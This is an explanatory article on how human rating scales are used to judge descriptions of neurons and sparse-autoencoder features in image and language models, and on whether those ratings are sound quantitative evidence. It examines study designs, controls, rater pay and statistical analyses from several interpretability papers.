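# Human rating scales for neuron explanations, and whether the ratings count as quantitative evidence

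## Neuron descriptions and why people are asked to rate them

Human rating scales for neuron explanations are short questionnaires, often a single question, on which people score how well a verbal description captures what one small part of a neural network responds to. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of trained networks, use these scales mostly to compare methods that write such descriptions automatically. They might report that their own method averaged 4.1 out of 5 and an older one 3.6. Researchers disagree about whether such scores measure anything and, if so, what.

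### Neurons, activations and features

A network that classifies photographs passes each image through a series of layers, each containing many small computing units called neurons. A neuron's activation is the number it computes for a given input. In convolutional networks, the usual design for image recognition, what researchers call a neuron is strictly a channel, which applies the same computation at every position in the image, producing a grid of numbers. Researchers reduce the grid to one number by taking its mean or maximum.

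*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) shows the images that most activate a neuron in an early layer of ResNet-50, a widely studied image classifier, next to the labels that several automatic methods gave the neuron: "stripes", "horizontal stripes", "lined". Each label is a description (many papers say "explanation"), meaning a word, phrase or sentence stating what the neuron responds to. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats a neuron as a function from inputs to activations, and a good description as an approximation of that function that a person can understand. If "stripes" is a good description, someone who reads it should be able to say which images will activate the neuron strongly and which will not.

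Language models also have neurons, which are intermediate values in a layer's feed-forward block. Each neuron has an activation for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) give "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as examples of possible descriptions.

Many neurons have no single meaning. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) shows one that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. This is called polysemanticity, and it is the main reason researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are small second networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many. A feature here is a direction in activation space, or a weighted mixture of neurons, and like a neuron it has an activation for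 each input. If the training goes well, dog faces and cupcakes end up as separate features. People describe and rate features in much the same way as neurons, so what follows about neurons also applies to features unless otherwise stated.

### Four ways to write a description

Researchers once worked out the meaning of neurons by looking at images one neuron at a time, which gives good descriptions but is very slow. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 of them, too many to describe by hand.

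For image networks, four automatic methods turn up again and again in the rating studies:

- Network Dissection, from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, gives a neuron one label from a fixed list of 1,197 concepts, choosing the concept whose hand-labelled pixels overlap most with the image regions where the neuron is most active.
- MILAN, from Hernandez and colleagues, writes a free phrase about the 15 images that activate a neuron most, using a captioning model that learned from descriptions people had written for some 20,000 neurons.
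- CLIP-Dissect, from Oikarinen and Weng, takes any word list the user supplies and picks the word that best matches the neuron's pattern of activation, with the help of CLIP, a model that scores how well a text and an image go together.
- Describe-and-Dissect, from Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, captions the top images, has a language model condense the captions into a few candidate phrases, and then generates new images from each candidate to see which phrase holds up best when those images go through the network.

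Different methods can give very different descriptions of the same neuron. For one neuron that Bai and colleagues use to illustrate their questionnaire, the four methods returned "blinds", "grid", "Red and white colored objects" and "monochrome patterns". At most one or two of these can describe the neuron well, so somebody has to decide which.

### Hidden neurons have no answer key

Descriptions are easy to check in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron is designed to respond to one class, such as sea lions. The class name is therefore the correct description, and a computer can check a method's description against it. Oikarinen and Weng did this for ResNet-50 and found that CLIP-Dissect gave the exact class name to 95% of the output neurons when it chose from the list of 1,000 class names. For methods that write free text, where an exact match is unlikely, they instead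 measure how close the wording is to the class name.

Hidden neurons, the ones in all the earlier layers, have no names to check a description against, because training shaped them and no one assigned them a role. A high score on the output layer is only weak evidence that descriptions of hidden neurons are accurate, because output neurons are designed to correspond to things with names, while a hidden neuron may respond to a texture, a colour on one side of the frame or a mixture that English has no word for.

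One could try to make an answer key by asking people to write one. Hernandez and colleagues collected descriptions from three people for each of their 20,000 or so neurons, and later researchers had the option of scoring a new method by how closely its wording resembled what the people wrote. Bai and colleagues tried this and got an embarrassing result. If one gives every neuron in the collection the same description, "depictions", that constant answer scores better than any of the actual methods. They suspect that the people disagreed with one another so much that a bland word lands closer to the average answer than a specific one does, and they conclude that the collection is not reliable enough to rank methods. (The fault may lie partly in the automatic comparison of wordings. Either way the answer key does not work.)

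The remaining option is to have someone look at the images and judge the description directly. In early comparisons, the author often did this. Oikarinen and Weng coloured the descriptions in their figures green, yellow or red according to whether they thought the words matched the images, and they say the colouring is subjective. They later added a study with paid crowd workers to make the evaluation larger and more objective. Most rating studies are done for the same reasons. A method's inventors are poor judges of its output, and a figure showing a dozen neurons proves little about the thousands of others.

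### The standard rating task

Oikarinen and colleagues call the following procedure perhaps the most common way to evaluate a neuron explanation. Details vary, but the outline is stable.

A researcher picks a neuron, usually at random from some layer. She runs a large collection of images, the probing dataset, through the network and records the neuron's activation on every image. Then she keeps the images with the highest activations, commonly ten or fifteen. These are the neuron's top-activating inputs. (For a language model they are passages of text.)

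A worker on a crowdsourcing platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk sees the images together with a description, such as "stripes". In the version Bai and colleagues used, the worker rates agreement with the statement that the description "accurately describes most of the above 10 images". The worker picks one of five options, from "Strongly Disagree" through "Neither Agree nor Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and the researcher records the choice as a number from 1 to 5. Two more workers do the same, and the researcher averages the three numbers. If they are 5, 4 and 3, "stripes" gets a score of 4.0.

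The researcher repeats this for perhaps 200 neurons and averages again. Write r(k, j) for the score that rater j gives to the description of neuron k, with n neurons and m raters for each. The method's reported score is then

mean rating = (1 / nm) × Σₖ Σⱼ r(k, j)

To compare two methods, she has people rate both sets of descriptions for the same neurons and looks at which mean is higher.

Raters in this task see only images that strongly activate the neuron, and none on which its activation is low or moderate. Hernandez and colleagues caution that the most activating regions do not completely characterise what a neuron does in the network. Raters are shown only these images largely because of cost. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that having three people check one description against every image in their dataset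 would cost around $600. Crowd workers in Oikarinen and Weng's study received five cents per task, so three ratings of one description cost fifteen cents in wages.

### The fit of a description and the clarity of a neuron

In the task above, people give a fit rating, which scores how well a given description matches the inputs on the screen. Other studies ask for an interpretability rating, which scores how clear a meaning the neuron or feature seems to have, with or without a description. Feldhus and Kopf's survey of work on language models lists human judgements of a description's correctness separately from judgements of whether a feature has one meaning or several. Fit and interpretability ratings are easy to confuse because both may be numbers from 1 to 5 and both are reported as interpretability results.

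A neuron can be easy to interpret and still have a poor description. Oikarinen and Weng found a neuron in the first layer of ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, that their method labelled "zebra" although the neuron probably detects stripes. Suppose a rater sees ten striped objects, hardly any of them zebras. The rater should give the description "zebra" a 1 or a 2, but might well give the neuron a 5 for interpretability because the objects so clearly share stripes.

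Bau and colleagues had already encountered this problem on a larger scale. In the first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, their raters accepted 57 of 96 neurons as interpretable, but found the Network Dissection label descriptive for only 37% of those 57. In the fifth layer, they found the label descriptive for 71% of 194 interpretable neurons. Bau and colleagues attributed the poor result in the first layer to the concept list, which had too few words for simple colours and textures.

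*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of the work, describes how those neurons came to count as interpretable. Three people wrote short phrases for each neuron, and the researchers kept the phrase that was most common or that its writer felt surest of. The neuron passed if other raters judged that phrase valid. Interpretability in that study therefore meant that a phrase written by a person fit the neuron well, which is a stricter test than asking someone for a general impression of clarity.

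A vague enough description can also fit an unclear neuron well. Describe-and-Dissect described one neuron as "Visual Elements" before its final selection step. A rater would probably agree with that description for almost any ten photographs, and we would learn almost nothing about the neuron from that agreement.

This makes a low fit rating ambiguous, because the description may be bad or the neuron may have no good description. CLIP-Dissect labelled one first-layer neuron "music", which looks wrong, but the people who tried to describe the same neuron could not name a clear concept for it either. Oikarinen and Weng say that in many of the cases where their descriptions failed to match, the neuron itself had no simple description. Studies differ in whether they include such neurons. For their main comparison, Bai and colleagues drew neurons at random and kept the uninterpretable ones, but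 for a smaller test of design choices they left out neurons that the raters had deemed uninterpretable. The average rating should be lower in the first kind of sample even if the descriptions are equally good, so comparing two papers' means requires checking which neurons each one included.

A researcher can also leave out descriptions. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation*, Oikarinen and colleagues mention a large study in which people looked at a neuron's highest and lowest activating images, then predicted whether a new image strongly activated the neuron. This is a forced choice, in which the rater picks an option instead of giving a score.

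### Likert items, Likert scales and two kinds of number

In 1932, the psychologist Rensis Likert published a technique for measuring attitudes in which people respond to a set of related statements, each on an ordered range of options, and the researcher adds up their answers. Each statement is a Likert item, and the sum is the Likert scale. A single five-point agreement question is therefore not strictly a Likert scale, though people often call it one.

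Studies of neurons almost always use one item. A true Likert scale for the fit of a description might combine several, such as "this description matches most of the images", "I could use this description to pick out more images like these" and "this description leaves out nothing that the images have in common", for a total between 3 and 15. Using several items reduces the influence of a quirk in the wording of any one, and lets the researcher check whether the answers are consistent with each other, as they should be if all the items reflect the same thing. Averaging three raters' answers to a single item does not make up for the lack of other items, because misleading wording may bias all three raters in the same direction. Bai and colleagues also asked which of the four descriptions was best, but they used this question to discard responses in which the choice contradicted the ratings,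 and they reported its results separately from the ratings.

The answers to a single item are ordinal, which means that they have an order but the distances between them are unknown. "Agree" is above "Neither Agree nor Disagree", for example, but by an unknown amount. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Taking a mean treats the answers as interval data. Oikarinen and Weng ran a smaller study in which two evaluators answered yes, maybe or no. They scored these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0, choosing to place "maybe" exactly halfway. They point out that a layer could average 0.5 because every description is a "maybe", or because half of the descriptions match fully and the other half do not match at all.

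## Rating how well a description fits an image neuron

### Counts and votes before the rating scale

Early measurements of fit used no rating scale. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, showed Mechanical Turk workers the 60 images that most activated a neuron, cropped to the regions that activated it. The worker typed a name for what the images had in common, such as "car" or "vertical lines", marked the images that did not belong, and sorted the name into one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. The neuron's score, called precision, is the percentage of images that fit the name. Around 60% of the neurons in each layer scored above 75%, the cut-off for the rest of the analysis.

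The score is easy to interpret, because 85% means that the description fit 51 of 60 images. But each worker was rating a description she had just written herself, so a low score mostly means that the neuron's images have too little in common for any description to fit many of them.

By 2017 there was an automatic method to test, Network Dissection, and Bau and colleagues asked raters for a yes-or-no answer instead of a count. Raters saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of the patches. They accepted Network Dissection's labels for 54% to 59% of the interpretable neurons in AlexNet's three middle layers, between the 37% and 71% already given for the first and fifth layers.

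Those percentages look less bad next to the results for human-written phrases. A second group of raters accepted only 76% to 91% of the phrases people had written for the same neurons, depending on the layer, even though earlier raters had accepted all of them. The practical maximum on this test is therefore well below 100%, and the 71% in the fifth layer should be compared with 91%.

In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues compared methods by measuring how closely each method's wording matched descriptions they had collected from people, rather than by asking people to rate the fit. For an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, MILAN scored 0.38 and Network Dissection 0.24 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. These scores don't show whether someone looking at the images would accept either description, and Bai and colleagues' trouble with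 the constant answer "depictions" suggests that such scores are a poor substitute for asking people.

### CLIP-Dissect: two evaluators, then a crowd

Oikarinen and Weng ran two rating studies of their own method. The first is in their 2023 conference paper, and they added the second after publication.

For the first study they drew 50 random neurons from each of five layers in two networks: ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, and ResNet-18, a smaller relative trained on photographs of places. That makes 500 neurons. Two evaluators each looked at a neuron's ten most activating images and answered whether the description matched the set. They had written guidelines for each answer:

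- Yes: the description fits most of the ten images well.
- Maybe: it fits around half of them (three to six), or it fits most of them only roughly, for example because it is too generic.
- No: it fits most of the images poorly.

The mean rating was 0.655 on the 0-to-1 coding described earlier. The two evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of the neurons.

Oikarinen and Weng read the mean as a percentage and write that the descriptions were a good match for 65.5% of the neurons. But each "maybe" counts as half a match, so the share of "yes" answers could be anywhere from 31% to 65.5%.

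Oikarinen and Weng also used the evaluators' scores to decide which neurons are interpretable. CLIP-Dissect gives each label a similarity value, and they set the cut-off at the lowest value for which the neurons above it had an average score of at least 0.75. By that cut-off, 69.7% of the neurons in ResNet-18 and 77.8% in ResNet-50 count as interpretable. Falling below the cut-off is ambiguous in the same way as a low fit rating, since the list of 20,000 common English words may have lacked the right one for that neuron.

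The second study had three Mechanical Turk workers rate each neuron's description, for up to 200 neurons in each of the same ten layers. As before, workers saw ten images, but now they rated their agreement with the description from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The mean rating was 3.57, between "neither" and "agree". In the table, conv1 is the layer nearest the image and layer4 is the one nearest the output.

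| Layer | ResNet-18, evaluators (0 to 1) | ResNet-18, crowd (1 to 5) | ResNet-50, evaluators (0 to 1) | ResNet-50, crowd (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.805 | 3.83 | 0.815 | 3.90 |
| layer1 | 0.635 | 3.58 | 0.670 | 3.48 |
| layer2 | 0.635 | 3.56 | 0.550 | 3.41 |
| layer3 | 0.410 | 3.33 | 0.640 | 3.38 |
| layer4 | 0.695 | 3.71 | 0.695 | 3.50 |

The two studies put the layers in almost the same order. In both networks conv1 comes first and layer4 second, and the only reversal is between layer2 and layer3 of ResNet-50. This is decent evidence that the ratings pick up something real about the layers, since the raters and the scale both changed. (The neurons were not independent, because the second sample included all of the first.)

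The crowd's layer means vary less than the evaluators'. When the crowd's scores are converted to a scale from 0 to 1, its layer means range from 0.58 to 0.73, compared with 0.41 to 0.82 for the evaluators. The crowd's larger sample may explain some of this difference, because it makes extreme averages less likely. Careless answers would also narrow the range, because they pull every mean towards the same value.

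### A random word scores 2.61

As a control in the crowd study, Oikarinen and Weng replaced the descriptions of ten neurons per layer with words drawn at random from the list of 20,000. The random words received a mean score of 2.61, higher than the 1 to 2 one would expect, since a random word should hardly ever fit ten images.

The control shows that the workers were responding to the descriptions, since real ones scored almost a full point higher. But it also means that scores should be measured from the control's 2.61 rather than from the bottom of the scale. The average of 3.57 is 64% of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top, but only 40% of the way from 2.61 to the top. The weakest layer, at 3.33, is 30% of the way from 2.61 to the top. These percentages are only a rough guide because they treat the steps of the scale as equal. A description that averages 3.0 looks neutral,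 but it scores only 0.4 points higher than a word picked blindly.

Oikarinen and Weng attribute the high score to noise in crowdsourced evaluation, but random clicking can't fully explain it. Suppose attentive workers gave random words a 1, while the rest clicked at random and so averaged 3. About 80% of the answers would have to be random clicks for random words to average 2.61. Real descriptions would then average only 3.4 even if every attentive worker gave them a 5, but they actually averaged 3.57.

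Something else must have raised the score. Careless workers may lean towards "agree" instead of clicking evenly. Attentive workers may be charitable, choosing "disagree" over "strongly disagree" if they can find some link between the word and the images. Some random words may also fit by luck, since a list of common words includes vague ones. The mean doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but the distribution of answers would help. Many 2s would suggest charity, while a mixture of 1s and 4s would suggest carelessness or luck.

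There was no matching control at the top of the scale, so nobody knows whether a perfect method would score 4.9 or 4.3 on this task. An obvious control would be to show workers output-layer neurons with their correct class names and see how far below 5 they rate them. Bau and colleagues' second group of raters served roughly this purpose in 2017.

### Describe-and-Dissect: four descriptions on one screen

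Bai and colleagues released their study in 2024 and published it in a journal in 2025. Workers saw one description from each of the four methods, side by side under the same ten images, rated each description, and then picked the best. The sample was 800 neurons from ResNet-50 and 200 from ResNet-18, spread evenly over four layers, and three workers rated the descriptions for each neuron.

| | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
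|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, mean rating | 3.14 | 3.21 | 3.67 | 4.15 |
| ResNet-50, selected as best | 12.7% | 13.3% | 23.1% | 50.9% |
| ResNet-18, mean rating | 3.33 | 3.14 | 3.52 | 4.14 |
| ResNet-18, selected as best | 12.6% | 13.3% | 19.4% | 54.7% |

Describe-and-Dissect scores highest on both measures in both networks, and its lead is much larger than the reported margins of error, which are 0.06 or less. The lead looks bigger in the "selected as best" shares than in the ratings. CLIP-Dissect's share is slightly below the 25% expected if workers chose at random, even though its mean rating is well above neutral. A method can be second best on most screens and still get few votes. The two measures also put different methods last in ResNet-18, where Network Dissection has the higher mean rating but MILAN has slightly more votes.

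However, Bai and colleagues discarded the responses in which the vote and the ratings disagreed, so the votes are not independent confirmation of the ratings. This left 1,744 of 2,400 responses for ResNet-50 and 443 of 600 for ResNet-18.

A more serious worry is the choice of images. Raters saw the ten images that Bai and colleagues' own method had identified as most activating. Bai and colleagues defend this choice by saying that their image collection includes those used by the earlier methods. But they ranked images by mean activation, as CLIP-Dissect does, and they say that ranking by the maximum would probably have been better for MILAN. A neuron that responds strongly to one small spot may have quite different top images under the two rankings. MILAN's description could then be accurate for the images it was written from and wrong for the ones the raters saw.

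Describe-and-Dissect has the opposite advantage, since it captions top images selected in the same way as the ones raters see. Bai and colleagues see no choice of images that would be fair to every method, and advise readers to take the comparison "with a grain of salt". The gap to MILAN is about a full point, and it is hard to say how much of it would remain if the images were ranked differently. This objection applies less to the gap to CLIP-Dissect, which is about half a point, because both methods rank by the mean.

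Two smaller studies in the same paper test parts of the method. In one, raters gave 400 ratings to descriptions of 200 ResNet-50 neurons, produced with and without the final step that chooses among candidate phrases. The average rating was 3.97 with the step and 3.84 without it. The step made no difference in the first layer (3.54 either way) and helped most in the third (4.24 against 4.00). In the other study, volunteers rated descriptions produced with three different formulas for making that choice, without knowing which formula had produced which description. The averages were 3.95, 3.91 and 3.93.

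The last of these figures is for the formula used in the full method, so the same method on the same network scored 4.15, 3.97 and 3.93 in three studies. The lowest score came from the study that left out uninterpretable neurons, although leaving them out should have raised the score. Evidently, scores can differ by 0.2 between studies even when the descriptions are equally good.

### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

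Several newer studies of vision models ask people to do something other than rate fit. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues returned to a task similar to the one from 2014. Workers see a description and 15 images, drawn from the neuron's whole range of activation, and select the images that show the concept. On this test, Describe-and-Dissect no longer beats CLIP-Dissect.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), participants wrote a short description of a feature and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. CLIP measured the fit by comparing the description with crops from the nine most activating images. This reverses the usual roles, in which a network writes the description and a person judges it. The confidence ratings don't measure fit, since a participant can be confident in a wrong description.

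*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) also uses the yes/maybe/no scale, but its 16 participants, students with no background in the field, judged whether a feature was interpretable. For *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), 71 workers answered 1,000 questions about neurons' top images. The researchers collected three answers to each question and took the majority answer instead of averaging ratings.

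*From Input to Output* (2026) still uses the five-point fit rating. Two annotators scored sparse autoencoder features for how well a description fit the inputs and, separately, for how well a description fit the feature's effect on the output. A third score, also out of five, was for the plausibility of the overall account of what the feature does, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as a pass. Reporting the share of passes avoids the ambiguity of the 0.655 but loses the difference between a 4 and a 5.

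### How the design moves the score

Small differences in wording can favour one kind of description over another. A broad description such as "Visual Elements" should rate very well under Bai and colleagues' wording, which covers only accuracy. Under the guidelines for the two evaluators in the CLIP-Dissect study, it gets a "maybe" at best because it is too generic. A method that produces broad phrases would therefore score better under Bai and colleagues' wording.

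Highlighting has a similar influence. Bau and colleagues showed raters which patches activated the neuron, while Bai and colleagues chose not to highlight anything, reasoning that their method already crops the active regions. They report that for one neuron, which probably responds to animal ears, their method missed the ears and added the word "resting". Someone looking at whole photographs of resting animals could easily agree with that description, but would be less likely to agree if the ears were highlighted.

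Anchors are instructions that tie each answer to something a rater can check. The guidelines for the two evaluators come close to defining answers by a count, since a description that fits five of ten images gets a "maybe". The five-point agreement scale has only verbal labels. The statement that "stripes" describes most of the images is equally true whether it fits seven of ten or all ten. Some raters will use "strongly agree" for ten images and "agree" for seven, while others will use the two labels to express how sure they are or how apt they find the word. More points on the scale let raters make finer distinctions, but without anchors, raters may not all make the same distinctions.

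The number of images matters because a description has to cover all of them. Sixty images, as in 2014, go further down the neuron's ranking than ten do, and Oikarinen and Weng found that lower-ranked images tend to match the description less well. The same description should therefore score lower when raters see more images, unless the collection is so large that even the sixtieth image activates the neuron almost as strongly as the first.

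Showing several descriptions together makes the comparison fairer, since every method faces the same images and the same rater. It may also change the individual scores, because a mediocre description looks good next to a bad one. CLIP-Dissect allows a rough check, as workers rated its descriptions both alone and beside those of three rivals. Over the same four layers, its average was 3.44 alone and 3.67 beside the rivals in ResNet-50, and 3.55 and 3.52 in ResNet-18. The neurons and the screening also differed, so the rise in ResNet-50 may have nothing to do with showing the descriptions together. Whatever its cause, the rise is about half as large as Describe-and-Dissect's lead over CLIP-Dissect in that network, which is a good reason not to compare means from different papers.

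Pay affects how long people look. Hernandez and colleagues paid eight cents for a written sentence that took about 30 seconds, or $9.60 an hour. The crowd study of CLIP-Dissect paid five cents a task, so a worker would have to look at ten images and judge the description in 19 seconds to earn the same hourly rate. Bai and colleagues paid eight cents for four ratings and a final choice, so the same rate would give a worker 30 seconds for all five answers. Hurried raters probably miss the two or three images that don't fit the description, and they have little time to look up an unfamiliar word.

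Both studies admitted only workers in the United States with an approval rate above 98% and about 10,000 approved tasks. This record shows that earlier employers were satisfied, but not that the worker is paying attention now. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues checked attention more directly by mixing in three images that clearly did not belong, which workers had to mark before they could submit the task. Hernandez and colleagues made workers first pass a short test in which they chose the best caption for two neurons.

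The consistency check in the Describe-and-Dissect study can let careless workers through. A worker passes if the description they pick as "best" is one they rated highest or tied for highest. Someone who rates all four descriptions at random and then picks a "best" one at random has a 36% chance of passing. Someone who clicks "agree" four times always passes, because all four descriptions are tied. Such a worker gives every method a 4, which raises the weak methods' scores and narrows the gaps between methods. Adding a random word as a fifth description would have caught many of these workers and shown how people rate a description that doesn't fit.

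## Rating how interpretable a language-model feature is

In the studies of image neurons, paid strangers usually judged how well an automatically generated description fit a neuron. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders on language models mostly want to know whether the thousands of features they get have clearer meanings than neurons do, or than the features of a rival autoencoder. Their raters therefore read passages in which a feature is active and rate how interpretable it is. The rater is often one of the researchers or a colleague.

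### A rubric worth 14 points

Anthropic ran an early study of this kind in 2023 on a very small language model. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a short summary of the work, describes splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features that represent things such as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A "blinded human evaluator", who was not told whether he was scoring a feature or a neuron, gave the features much higher scores than the neurons. He was one of the project's researchers and had helped write the scoring rules.

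For each feature or neuron, he looked at the tokens that activated it and at the tokens it promotes, which are those it makes the model more likely to produce next. He formed an interpretation from both and then gave points for five things:

| What the rater scores | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0 to 3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0 to 5 |
| How well the promoted tokens fit it | 0 to 3 |
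| If some promoted tokens don't fit, whether the size of the effect separates them from those that do | 0 or 1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0 to 3 |

The maximum is 14 rather than 15, because a feature with full marks for its promoted tokens has no misfits to separate. (A feature can also reach 14 with two points for its promoted tokens and one for the separation, so a perfect total does not quite mean a perfect feature.)

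One of the features is active on long strings of the letters A, T, C and G. All ten passages that the researchers sampled from the upper part of its activation range were DNA sequences, and the tokens it promotes most are fragments such as AGT and GCC. The interpretation "DNA sequences" should get full or nearly full marks. A neuron from the same layer responds to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, but also to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. A rater may find no interpretation that covers all of these, and without one cannot award points.

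The researchers also wanted to avoid judging only the strongest activations, because a neuron with several meanings can seem to have just one when a rater sees only its top passages. They divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals, sampled passages evenly across them, and had the evaluator score each interval against the interpretation of the whole feature. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

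The median neuron scored 0, meaning the evaluator couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12. The researchers considered features "quite interpretable" above 8, a threshold they describe as very subjective. The interpretations also fit higher-activation intervals better than lower-activation ones.

A gap between 0 and 12 is too large to be explained by where one person draws the line between a 2 and a 3. But the 412 scores are weaker evidence than 412 independent scores would be, because intervals from the same feature share an interpretation and will tend to score alike. One person also gave all the scores, so nobody knows how closely another rater would have agreed.

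The researchers left out 460 of the 4,096 features before scoring, 168 because they were never active and 292 because they were active on fewer than one in a million inputs and were odd in other ways. They thought that almost none of the very rarely active features were interpretable. Leaving out the 460 probably didn't affect the result much. If they had all been included with a score of zero, the median would have fallen to the score now at about the 44th percentile.

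### Neurons and random networks as comparisons

In their work on sparse feature circuits, Marks and colleagues (2024) had people rate interpretability on a single scale from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6, random sparse autoencoder (SAE) features averaged 52.8, and features from one of their circuits averaged 81.5. A circuit here is a set of features that together produce a particular behaviour of the model.

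The gaps could differ because the two studies used different models, but the scoring rules would also make them differ. Under Anthropic's rubric, a rater with no hypothesis must give a zero, while an equally puzzled rater using a 100-point scale can give a 20 or a 30. Medians also make the contrast starker than means do, since a third of the neurons could have scored well on the rubric without raising the median above zero.

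More surprisingly, circuit SAE features scored 29 points above random SAE features, a larger gap than the 20 points between random features and random neurons. How researchers choose features can therefore affect the ratings more than whether they rate features or neurons. The 81.5 average is for circuit features, and a typical feature from the same autoencoders would score much lower.

Comparing features with neurons is useful but not enough. Text is full of regularities, so a feature might look meaningful even if the network has learned nothing. The Anthropic researchers checked for this by shuffling the entries of the model's weight matrices and training an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the new features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary subsets of familiar kinds of text, such as code, and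 the researchers could not find interpretations of these that made much sense.

That was an informal look, not blinded scoring. The single-token features are also a problem for the rubric. "The word *nature*" is a confident and specific interpretation that fits the activating tokens perfectly, so it would earn 3 + 5 + 3 = 11 points even if the tokens the feature promotes made no sense. A feature of a network with scrambled weights could therefore score well above the threshold of 8.

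Later work on automated scoring makes this more worrying. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models of many sizes and on randomly initialised versions of them. In many settings, the usual automated scores did not distinguish the trained models from the random ones. Human raters might do better, and Anthropic's informal look suggests that they would. But confirming this would require mixing features from a random network into the set that blinded raters score, much as Oikarinen and Weng mixed random words into their descriptions.

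### Yes, maybe or no

By 2024 researchers were more interested in whether new types of autoencoder were better than old ones than in whether features were better than neurons. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced a design that decides which features are active separately from how strongly. These Gated SAEs reproduced the model's activations more accurately than the older design with the same number of active features. The greater accuracy would be of little use if the features had become harder to understand, so the team had people rate them.

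A rater saw one feature at a time in an open-source viewer and decided whether there was an explanation of its behaviour, especially on the passages that activated it most. She typed in the explanation if she had one and answered "Yes" (interpretable), "Maybe" or "No". The features came in random order, and the viewer did not show which autoencoder or part of the model each came from.

The study covered two language models, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. For each, the team had trained Gated and ordinary ("baseline") autoencoders at three sites in several layers: the output of the feed-forward block (MLP), the output of the attention block, and the residual stream, which carries the running total from layer to layer. For Pythia, five raters each judged one feature from every autoencoder, for a total of 150 features (5 raters × 3 sites × 5 layers × 2 designs). For Gemma, seven raters judged 192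 features, with one rater doing a double share.

This arrangement lets each Gated feature be paired with a baseline feature from the same model, site and layer that the same person rated, giving 171 pairs. Pairing matters because raters differ in strictness and some layers are harder to interpret than others. A strict rater lowers the scores of both designs equally, so her strictness cancels out in the difference within each pair. The paired features can still be very different, since one may respond to commas and the other to tax law, and this random variation adds a lot of noise.

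Rajamanoharan and colleagues sort the feature pairs into a three-by-three contingency table by the answer for the baseline feature and the answer for the Gated feature. Pairs on the diagonal got the same answer for both features and favour neither design, so the comparison depends on whether more of the remaining pairs favour the Gated design or the baseline.

To test this, they scored "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2, took the difference for each pair, and applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the differences by size and checks whether those in favour of Gated SAEs carry more of the total rank than one would expect by chance. The results were:

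| Pairs | Mean advantage of Gated | 90% interval | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 171 | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.060 |
| Pythia-2.8B | – | −0.07 to 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-7B | – | −0.04 to 0.29 | 0.13 |
| MLP outputs, both models | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Attention outputs, both models | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Residual stream, both models | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | 0.59 |

An advantage of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 2 is small. Over 171 pairs, it equals a net gain of about 22 steps, where one step is a difference such as "Yes" for the Gated feature and "Maybe" for the baseline feature. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that Gated features are at least comparable to baseline features, but can't say whether Gated features are better. That seems right, because the lower end of the interval is zero, which leaves little room for Gated features to be noticeably worse. A high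 p-value alone would not show that the two designs are comparable, since a tiny study would produce one too.

Almost all of the advantage comes from MLP outputs. Comparing three sites calls for a p-value below about 0.017 instead of the usual 0.05, and 0.003 is well below that. However, the team also broke the data down by model, layer and rater, and one striking number isn't surprising among so many breakdowns. I would treat it as a reason to run a second study on MLP outputs.

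Several of the same researchers ran another study later in 2024, when they introduced a design called JumpReLU. They compared it with Gated SAEs and a third design, TopK, on the language model Gemma 2 9B. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 autoencoders, 405 features in total. They again answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No", but the question was now whether the feature was mostly monosemantic, meaning that it has one main meaning, and they saw passages from its whole range of activation. A feature with a clear meaning at its highest activations but not at lower ones could get a "Yes" in the first study and a "Maybe" in the second.

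The three designs received similar shares of each answer, but with 135 features per design, the study could only have detected fairly large differences. If about half of the features in each design got a "Yes", the margin of error on the difference between two designs would be around 12 percentage points. The researchers compared the overall distributions of answers, although they could have compared paired ratings as before, since every rater had judged every autoencoder.

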